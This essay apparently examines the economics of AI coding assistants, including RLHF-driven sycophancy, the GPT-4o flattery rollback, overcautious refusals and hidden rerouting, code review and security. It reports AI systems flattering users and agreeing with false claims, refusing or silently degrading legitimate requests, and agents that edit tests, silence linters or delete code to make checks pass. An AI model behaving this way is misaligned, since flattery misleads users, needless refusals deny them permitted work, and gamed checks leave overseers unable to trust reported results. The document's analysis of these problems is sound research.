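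### How ratings train an assistant to agree

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They may be customers or paid raters.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives any answer a score.
3. The assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

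If people pick the agreeing answer slightly more often than the correcting one, the reward model will tend to score agreement slightly higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that the third step can then turn a small difference into a large one. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly training favours high scores.

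Suppose an assistant agrees with a certain false claim 20 percent of the time before this training, and people choose agreement over correction in 55 of 100 comparisons. The standard formula turns that preference into a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. After training, the assistant would agree 41 percent of the time with *β* at 5, and 65 percent with *β* at 10. If people instead chose the correction 55 times, training with *β* at 5 would cut agreement to about 8 percent. The effect is small when the assistant is already sure of the facts, so with *β* at 5, an agreement rate of 1 percent would rise only to about 3 percent.

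*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that people favour agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

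Sharma and colleagues also tested how the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored responses to common misconceptions. They compared corrections with very persuasive answers that agreed with the misconception, each the best of 4,096 attempts. The agreeing answer outscored a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually won, but it lost 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Similarly, developers at Google complained less about a correct warning once its text explained the problem.

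Agreeableness has causes other than ratings. Claude 2 was already agreeable before reinforcement learning, which increased some kinds of agreeableness but not others. More recent work finds that the effect of ratings also depends on the question. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, and correcting answers did at least as well on the rest.

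An assistant that agrees is also often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated valid from invalid claims in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from different models, people chose the more agreeable answer in 28 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20 percent, and the rest were ties. People also chose the more agreeable answer more often for many valid claims, where agreement does no harm. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap rose to 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but annotators from five countries in another collection slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. People's choices thus give companies some reason to train agreeable assistants, but a weaker and less uniform one than the simple claim that people prefer agreement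 suggests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company training an assistant to be too agreeable is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept agreeableness in check.

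Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None of the tests required for a release measured agreeableness. OpenAI chose to follow the favourable user data rather than the testers' impressions.

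OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had judged this behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

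The trial suggests that users can like a more agreeable assistant at first. But OpenAI gave no figures, and the update also changed the model's memory and used fresher data, so users may have liked something else about it. We also can't tell whether the market punished the update, because OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after many users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). These users told OpenAI that they preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. The restored model was still known for its people-pleasing style, and some users became attached to it. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose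 it each day.

Fortune (2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. The figure probably understates how many liked the model, because people had to pay for access and select it over the default. Warmth also differs from agreeableness, since a friendly assistant can still say that an idea won't work. The protests show that a committed minority wanted the old style, and OpenAI took this into account when designing later models.

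### Do people return to an assistant that agrees?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this preference directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, they randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In another, 804 people read a single reply to an imagined conflict.

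The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the approving assistant:

| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in its ability | +6% | +8% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |

In the real-conflict experiment, the difference in people's stated likelihood of using the assistant again was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. That could matter to a company with millions of users, but participants only reported their intentions, and nobody checked whether they came back. Many participants also described the approving assistant as objective or fair. Like Akerlof's used-car buyers, they had trouble judging the quality of what they got.

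The comparison was also extreme. In the live conversations, one assistant had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other had to treat them as the opposite, according to the instructions in an earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being praised. The experiments didn't include a balanced adviser that agreed with some points and challenged others, which might have done as well as the approving one.

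### Does this carry over to programming?

Programmers often discover bad advice within a minute, whereas someone who gets bad advice about a quarrel may never find out. If the assistant wrongly agrees that a function accepts dates as text, for example, the program may crash the first time it runs. Companies can also train coding assistants with tests instead of ratings. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward tracks correctness, as a good test does, it should not favour agreement with a mistake.

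Even where a company relies on ratings, a strong preference for correction in a few cases can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in many. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time in nine kinds of comparison, but only 2 percent of the time in a tenth, where agreement makes the program crash. Under the formula used earlier, the nine add about 0.2 each in favour of agreement, or 1.8 altogether, while the tenth subtracts 3.9. If all ten kinds are equally common, the average favours correction.

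But tests don't cover every question that programmers ask. A design that stores customers' passwords unencrypted can pass every test, and a poorly designed database may work well until a shop has a million orders. If an assistant politely approves such a design, it causes no immediate trouble. One would therefore expect programmers to punish mistaken agreement about facts that the computer soon checks, and to reward agreement more often on questions of design, security and whether to skip a precaution.

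Evidence about programmers' preferences is scarce. Copilot Arena, a research tool for code editors, offers programmers two AI completions and records which one they pick. These choices show which code programmers like, but seldom whether they prefer agreement, because a half-typed line rarely contains an opinion. The trial users of GPT-4o and the participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were general users, and most of their questions had little to do with code.

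There is better evidence that assistants can be too agreeable about technical work than that developers prefer them that way. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants, all now more than three years old, for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. The assistants gave more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written the work or to like it, and more negative feedback when the user said they disliked it. A programmer who asks for a review of "my code" makes a similar request. In Liu and Gao's more recent test, code auditors based on language models found fewer vulnerabilities when a note falsely stated that a safety check was present. This shows that models can accept a false premise about code, but not that programmers want them to.

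Coding assistants may also become agreeable because of choices made by people who don't program. Companies often sell the same model for personal advice and for coding, so a habit it learns from one group of users can affect the other. The habit can be hard to find in the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected one. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6 percent of the time. Agreeableness still passed to the trained model, apparently through subtle differences across many examples.

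Personalisation can also make assistants agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A coding tool that remembers a programmer's preferences could have the same problem, although the study's questions weren't specifically about code.

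### Refusals and rerouted requests

An assistant can also object too much. Refusing a harmless request is like a false positive from a static analyzer, except that the user may be unable to ignore it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced safeguards that send requests on some topics, including cybersecurity, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the safeguards to be cautious and warned that they would catch some harmless requests. On average, they took effect in less than 5 percent of sessions.

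For somebody with ten sessions a day, 5 percent would mean one affected session every two days. But the rate might depend on the work, since a security researcher might trigger the safeguards constantly and a programmer who writes shop pages might never see them. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so customers had reason to object when Opus answered instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards might reroute legitimate security work and expected this to become less common as testing continued.

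Complaints began almost immediately. Silicon Canals reports that the safeguards were rerouting routine biology questions, such as those about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines. Developers were angrier about a hidden safeguard. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov objected that Fable 5 would secretly give worse help to people developing advanced language models. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers worried hidden changes could distort their evaluations. It describes the safeguard as a defence against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

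After complaints, Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and promised to reroute suspected distillation requests openly, but it kept the restriction. WinBuzzer notes that a visible safeguard may be easier to probe for weaknesses and may produce more false positives until Anthropic improves its detection. At least some developers evidently preferred an open refusal to hidden interference.

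It is harder to tell whether customers left. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 as unavailable on 16 June, so a fall in its use that month would not show that people disliked the safeguards. Anthropic seems to have kept some form of rerouting, because Artificial Analysis tested later Claude models with a "default fallback" setting in October. Anthropic also offered a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. This lets Anthropic reduce refusals for the people with the strongest professional reasons to want that, while keeping the safeguards for everyone else.

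### Do models that admit ignorance gain users?

An assistant that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* uses difficult factual questions to measure how often models give wrong answers in such cases. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In the October 2026 version, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

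Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 percent of its answers correct. Its net score, roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46. That implies it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of around 70 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Claude was more accurate but also far more likely to guess, so a buyer might reasonably choose either.

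These scores don't show which model people use more, and rival models also differ in price, speed and coding ability. But rankings give companies some reason to reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10 percent of the weight in its overall index and the avoidance of guesses 5 percent. If nothing else changed, cutting the hallucination rate from 70 to 5 percent would raise a model's overall score by about 3 points. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro led an earlier version of the index by 4 points, with a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. But a model that stops guessing also loses the answers it would have guessed correctly, which lowers its accuracy score, and accuracy has twice the weight.

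Programmers may mind some guesses less than other users do. Artificial Analysis (2025) observes that attempts that might fail can be useful in coding new features. A compiler or a test can reject a wrongly guessed function name within seconds, but a wrong guess about whether a package encrypts data by default can go unnoticed until somebody steals the data. As with agreement, programmers have more reason to reward an honest "I don't know" when nothing else will quickly expose a mistake.

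### Why companies may want assistants that object

Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce agreeableness, because people prefer agreeable assistants and keep using them. This argument is weaker for coding agents, because agreeing with a mistaken user wastes more time on longer tasks. Suppose one request in twenty rests on a false assumption, and the user needs two minutes to deal with an objection. If a mistaken chat answer wastes five minutes, checking every assumption would save an average of only 15 seconds per request, so a user would sensibly prefer an assistant that just answers. If an agent would otherwise work for four hours on the wrong thing, the average saving is 12 minutes, which justifies the two-minute interruption.

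Claude Code users often reject the agent's plans. They might also accept an agent that corrects their own plans, although that would be less pleasant than rejecting the agent's.

Business buyers could strengthen the incentive against flattery, because they have little use for an agent that flatters their programmers and can count finished tasks, failed releases and hours of rework instead of asking whether an answer felt good. But a company that counts only completed tasks could reward an agent that carries out a flawed plan without comment, because the task is finished long before the flaw causes trouble.

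Companies also have ways to reduce agreeableness without giving up human ratings. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that lowers the score of answers that agree with a false claim, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest rebalancing the training examples. To use the penalty, companies need a reliable way to recognise unwarranted agreement, or the assistant will learn to disagree with users who are right.

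OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode suggests that a company can see a commercial or reputational reason to limit agreeableness. It promised to test for agreeableness before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if users in a trial liked it. OpenAI has also tried to make its assistants comply more readily with harmless requests, and Techzine reports that it presented its newer models as an improvement on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Limiting agreeableness is compatible with reducing refusals, since an assistant can help with a request and still point out a mistake in it.

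Keeping the promise may be difficult, because user ratings arrive much faster than evidence of whether the advice worked. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. It can learn from thumbs-up clicks within days whether users like an update, but a business customer may not notice the harm from bad advice until long after the next update.

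## Review, testing and spending when agents write the code

Even an assistant that points out its user's mistakes writes code that somebody has to check, and the amount of such code is growing quickly. Google reports that agents generate 75 percent of its new code, according to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). If people keep reviewing at their old pace, changes will either pile up or get less attention. But agents can also do some of the checking, so review doesn't have to become less careful as the amount of code grows.

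### Cursor in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption by when a Cursor configuration file first appeared, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed over the same months. For example, if warnings rose by 40 percent in the adopting projects and by 10 percent in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor would be roughly 30 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed alike without Cursor. They had followed similar paths before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

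In the first month after adoption, projects made 55 percent more commits and added three to five times as many lines of code. In the second month, commits were up 14.5 percent, and after that there was no significant gain in speed. The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a static analyzer the researchers ran on every project, rose by 30 percent on average, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42 percent.

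Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the code base, they found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, though complexity was still 9 percent higher. So Cursor's users probably produced about as many warnings per thousand lines as before, but they wrote more code and didn't fix proportionally more warnings.

Projects with more warnings and complexity later slowed down. But the researchers (He et al.) estimate that warnings would have had to rise by about 500 percent, or complexity by about 300 percent, to cancel the gain in speed. They think it highly plausible that many developers got frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Projects showed a gain in speed in months when developers were still editing the Cursor configuration.

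The study covers volunteers using tools that are now more than a year old, and newer agents are much more capable. Companies also often require reviews and tests that a small open-source project can skip.

### More code than finished work

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied newer tools and found a gain that lasted. It followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot. Early adopters merged an estimated 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

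All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they warn that merged pull requests are an imperfect measure. Engineers can split the same work into smaller pieces, and the count doesn't show whether the code was good. It also leaves out the reviewers' work. If a team merges 24 percent more pull requests but spends the same hours reviewing them, each one gets about 19 percent less review time.

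Two larger studies tracked the extra code through later stages on its way to customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated the combined effect of code completion and two generations of agents.

| Increase after adoption | Microsoft | 718 companies | GitHub developers |
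|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | Not measured | 20% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 24% (merged) | 23% | 150% |
| Finished work | Not measured | No significant increase | 30% (releases) |

Chen and Stratton counted work as finished when a company marked a task or project complete. Their estimates rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12 percent. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

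Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a weak-link effect, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with this elasticity and equal weight on both, ten times as much code with the same human effort raises final output by only 26 percent, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than that.

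Checking is now the bottleneck. Companies might relieve it by buying faster or better checking, or by checking less.

### Who reviews agents' work

In open source, people often check code less when an agent helped write it. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compares pull requests that people wrote with and without an agent's help, in the same projects and over the same period. The table shows the share of merged pull requests that had no comment or review from any person except the author.

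| Author's earlier code in the project | With an agent | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Among the top half of contributors | 61% | 15% |
| Among the lower half | 58% | 23% |
| None | 87% | 23% |
| All authors | 79% | 20% |

The gap exists in every row, so it doesn't arise just because newcomers use agents more. The result for the last group is puzzling, because strangers to a project usually get the most scrutiny. Projects merged their agent-assisted work after about four hours on average, compared with almost four days for similar authors without an agent. A stranger normally has to wait for a maintainer, so many of these authors may have had permission to merge their own changes. Gao and colleagues suspect that people mostly used agents for easy tasks, which would need less review.

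Pull requests that an agent opened under its own account were received differently. People commented on or reviewed 98 percent of those that projects merged, and projects rejected almost half of all such pull requests. But comments aren't always reviews, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that people who commented on AI-generated pull requests were often giving the agent instructions. It also found that most of these pull requests got no review at all, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest.

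AI-written code seems to take people more work to review than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The companies in Chen and Stratton's data had the same problem. Many open-source developers avoid the extra work by skipping review.

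Some maintainers instead limit which pull requests they consider. The blog post *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, a project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. This saves the maintainers time, but it also turns away good work from strangers.

Knowing that an AI wrote the code doesn't necessarily make reviewers more careful. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

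### Feeling faster and being faster

Developers may adopt an agent because it makes them feel faster, whether or not it does. The best-known evidence comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

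The developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

Perhaps people misjudge the time because an assistant's speed is easy to notice, while the delays are spread over many short waits and corrections. An agent can also make work less tiring without making it quicker. In METR's next trial, one developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

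METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools, did not repeat the slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimate that AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits. Either result could be due to chance, but the true gain was probably larger, because between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

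Models have improved a lot since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI.

Even if agents now save time, people may still overestimate how much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains in value. It could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff,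 who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

A team that overestimates how much time its agent saves may blame its safeguards for delays that come mostly from correcting the agent's code. It has little reason to look for the hours it loses to rework, but it easily notices the ten minutes it spends waiting for a scanner.

Developers also adopt agents because colleagues do. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer would try Copilot's command-line agent were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. Earlier research on security tools, also led by Emerson Murphy-Hill, found that having seen others use them was the strongest predictor of adoption. However, colleagues can easily see that somebody finished a feature in an afternoon, but not that a scanner prevented a break-in, so imitation will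 tend to spread agents faster than checks on their work.

### How secure agent-written code is

People can also misjudge the security of their code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), participants completed security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant they used is now obsolete, but overconfidence would still reduce demand for checks, because people who think their code is safe have little reason to scan it.

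Agents can still write insecure code, and what they write depends partly on the code around it. Sun and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked agents to write 96 small web applications in a repository that already contained other applications, keeping the task the same but varying whether the neighbouring code was secure. They then removed a section from real C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory-safety flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project either did or didn't contain the necessary safety check.

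Insecure neighbouring code reduced the share of correct and secure web applications by an average of only 3.4 percent, compared with having no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ projects, results with secure and insecure surrounding code differed by an average of 35.4 percent. This second test included agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem isn't limited to old models. Agents copied fewer flaws when told to be careful about security and more when told to follow the project's style, but no instruction stopped the copying.

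When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake but didn't use it while writing. A second pass could therefore be well worth the money. But the agents reviewed only code known to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often they would flag safe code by mistake.

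Results on another benchmark seem much worse. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SecureVibeBench, which has 105 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure in only 23.8 percent of tasks. Some of the failures may have been secure code that didn't work, so this result doesn't establish the review's conclusion that agents are wrong about security more often than they are right.

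Both benchmarks also draw their tasks from places where human programmers had already made a serious mistake. Agents probably do better on ordinary code, so these results don't measure how secure a typical company's agent-written code is. They are still a reason for a company with many old flaws to fix them before giving agents more work. A flaw in unused code may do no harm until an agent copies it into a program that customers use.

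### Agents that read the warnings

Agents can check false alarms without getting bored, and for much less money than engineers. Under the earlier assumptions, Google spent about $51 of engineer time reading FindBugs warnings for each fix. At the prices in the Tencent experiment, a language model could judge the same number of alarms for less than a dollar.

If only an agent reads the warnings, Google's 10 percent limit on effective false positives makes less sense. An analyzer that was right one time in five could be worth running. False alarms would still cause problems, though, because an agent might respond to one by changing correct code. Somebody would then have to review an unnecessary change or, worse, repair a new fault.

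Compilers, type checkers and tests give agents the same quick feedback they give people, and an agent can try again without interrupting anyone. Teams should probably set these tools to run after every edit, since agents in the benchmarks described earlier used TypeScript's checker in only one run out of ten when the choice was theirs.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) finds that feedback from a dedicated external checker, CodeAssure, lets cheaper agents repair violations of a project's rules. To see whether ordinary tools would have been enough, the researchers also ran nine free ones with standard settings on pull requests containing 31 planted defects. A Rust build with Clippy, Rust's linter, found six of the ten defects in Rust code. That is useful for a free tool, but standard settings can't include a rule that exists only in one company's guidelines, and someone has to write such rules down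 before any checker or agent can apply them.

Some evidence suggests that people use agents to add tests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites research by Dakhel and colleagues, who found that agents had contributed to testing in about 60 percent of the repositories that had adopted them. Some Microsoft engineers also reported that agents wrote repetitive tests faster, and one used an agent to split up a huge test project, a job the engineer would never have taken on before. These findings don't show whether projects have more tests per line of code than before. In the Cursor study, by contrast, warnings grew along with the code, although an agent could have fixed many of them.

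A test also loses much of its value if it rests on the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose the online shop wants delivery dates in the customer's time zone, but the agent assumes the shop's own. It may write code that produces the wrong date and a test that expects that date. The test then passes, giving the programmer false reassurance.

Agents can also satisfy a check without fixing the problem. An agent that has to make a failing test pass can change the test, and one that has to remove a warning can delete the code, add a comment that silences the linter or, in TypeScript, give a value the type "any". Each of these lowers the count of problems just as a real repair would, so a manager who watches only that count can't tell the difference. One remedy is to require a person's approval whenever an agent edits an existing test or adds an exception to a rule. Such changes should be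 rare enough that people will still read them.

Agents increasingly review each other's work too, which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) call "closed-loop AI review" in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that a review agent should run automatically before every merge and pass or block the change, as a compiler does. This would be an improvement for the many pull requests that nobody reviews. But Google made a check a compiler error only if it never blocked correct code, and an AI reviewer can't be guaranteed to meet that standard. If it wrongly blocks too many changes, developers will find a way around it, as they did with permission prompts.

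### What the spending shows

Companies are spending heavily on agents. Most sellers charge large customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that a large organisation's bill can reach millions of dollars a year. They cite Fortune's calculation about a Meta employee who used 281 billion tokens in 30 days. At $5 per million tokens, that would cost more than $1.4 million.

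Workers value the tools highly as well. In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries, and by its estimates some respondents would have paid more than they earned. Employers also get most of the benefit from faster work, so an employee's answer isn't a good measure of the tools' full value. METR suggests asking the same question about other tools that improve productivity. If a future survey included type checkers and scanners, it would allow a rare direct comparison between what people would pay for speed and for checking.

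Until then, it is tempting to compare the revenue of companies that sell coding agents with that of companies that sell review and security products. This would be misleading for several reasons:

- An agent's bill includes checking. When an agent runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, the customer pays for every step, and the seller's accounts record it all as revenue from a coding agent.
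- Many of the most popular safeguards are free. TypeScript, ESLint and Ruff have millions of users and hardly any sales.
- Security products can sell because an auditor requires them. Coverity sold well even to customers who left most of the old faults in place.
- More code means more to scan. If agents double a company's code and its scanner charges by the line, the scanner's revenue doubles, even if the company cares no more about security than before.

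The buyer's own interests also affect sales. Shortly after the study at Microsoft ended, an internal announcement indicated that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Microsoft's own Copilot command-line agent. The switch would presumably reduce Claude Code's sales to Microsoft, but not because engineers had stopped liking it.

Acquisitions are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic bought Bun, a JavaScript runtime, in December 2025, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Astral, the maker of Ruff. Both tools include safeguards but became popular mainly for their speed, and speed matters even more when an agent may run them hundreds of times a day. The deals also give the buyers experienced engineers and control over software that their own products or customers rely on. So the deals show that AI companies want fast developer tools, but they are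 weak evidence of how much those companies value the safeguards.

### Product or bundled feature

Routine checking seems to be becoming a built-in feature of the tools that write code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb list Copilot, Codex, Gemini Code Assist and Amazon Q among the products that both write and review pull requests. Anthropic made its automated check on agents' actions the default and stopped charging most users for the extra computing. Customers who already pay for an agent have little reason to buy a separate product for checks the agent includes.

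Like Dependabot's default cooldown, a check that comes with the agent can reach people who would never have bought or configured one. But the seller decides how strict the check is, and its incentives depend on how it charges. A seller that charges by the token earns more from each extra round of review, while one that charges a fixed monthly fee has a reason to review less, because it pays for the computing itself. In both cases, a reviewer that keeps finding serious faults makes the seller's own coding agent look bad.

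This leaves some room for companies that sell only verification. CodeRabbit and Sourcery, for example, sell AI review for code that other companies' agents write. An independent reviewer can be stricter and may notice mistakes that the writing agent's own model tends to miss. An auditor may refuse to accept a check by the same company that wrote the code. Customers who face such audits, or who would lose a great deal if the code failed, are the most likely to buy verification for its own sake.

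Bundling makes it harder to learn what verification is worth to everyone else. A programmer who leaves an agent's review switched on may value it, or may never have noticed it. A seller could find out by offering some customers the same agent without the review at a lower price and counting how many accept.

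## Losses after incidents, liability and regulation

Customers may not learn that a vendor's bundled checks were too weak until something goes wrong. They could then leave, investors could sell their shares, and courts or regulators could make the vendor pay. A vendor that expects such losses has a reason to build safeguards even if buyers can't judge them in advance.

### What a security flaw costs shareholders

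Telang and Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, examined 147 announcements of security flaws in the products of 18 software companies between 1999 and 2004. In an event study, they estimated how each company's share price would have moved with the rest of the market and attributed the difference to the announcement. Vendors lost, on average, about 0.6 percent of their market value, or roughly $860 million, per announcement.

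If a software share typically moves by 2 percent a day for unrelated reasons, a 0.6 percent loss would be undetectable in a single case. Averaging 147 independent cases would reduce the standard error to less than 0.2 percentage points, so the loss probably wasn't due to chance. But several announcements often concerned the same company, so the cases weren't all independent and the average is less certain than this calculation implies.

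Vendors lost more when the flaw was severe, when they were small and when they had strong competitors. The last two findings fit Anderson's argument that switching costs protect dominant companies. Vendors also lost more if they had no patch ready when the flaw became public. This gives them a reason to repair flaws quickly, but not necessarily to prevent them.

The average loss can't apply to every flaw. Microsoft now patches about 1,000 vulnerabilities a year, and if each cost it 0.6 percent of its value, it would lose more than 99 percent of that value within a year. Telang and Wattal found their cases in newspapers and security bulletins, so their result mainly covers flaws that made the news. In *Understanding the Hidden Cost of Software Vulnerabilities*, Anwar, Khormali and colleagues (2018) later used a national vulnerability database and a different statistical model, and found losses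 in some parts of the software industry and none in others.

### CrowdStrike after the outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that watches computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that told this software to examine a 21st value when it had only 20. The software read past the end of a list and crashed Windows on about 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once, so it could not stop after the first few crashes. It has since added a check for this error and now releases such updates in stages.

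CrowdStrike's shares fell 11 percent that day and had lost more than a third of their value by early August. GuruFocus' *CrowdStrike Holdings Inc (NAS:CRWD)* lists delayed deals, longer sales cycles and uncertain legal exposure among the company's problems when it next reported results. CrowdStrike also offered customers "commitment packages", which temporarily reduced what it earned from selling them more products.

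Most customers stayed. The table shows annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions:

| Date | Recurring revenue | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2024 | $3.86 billion | 32% |
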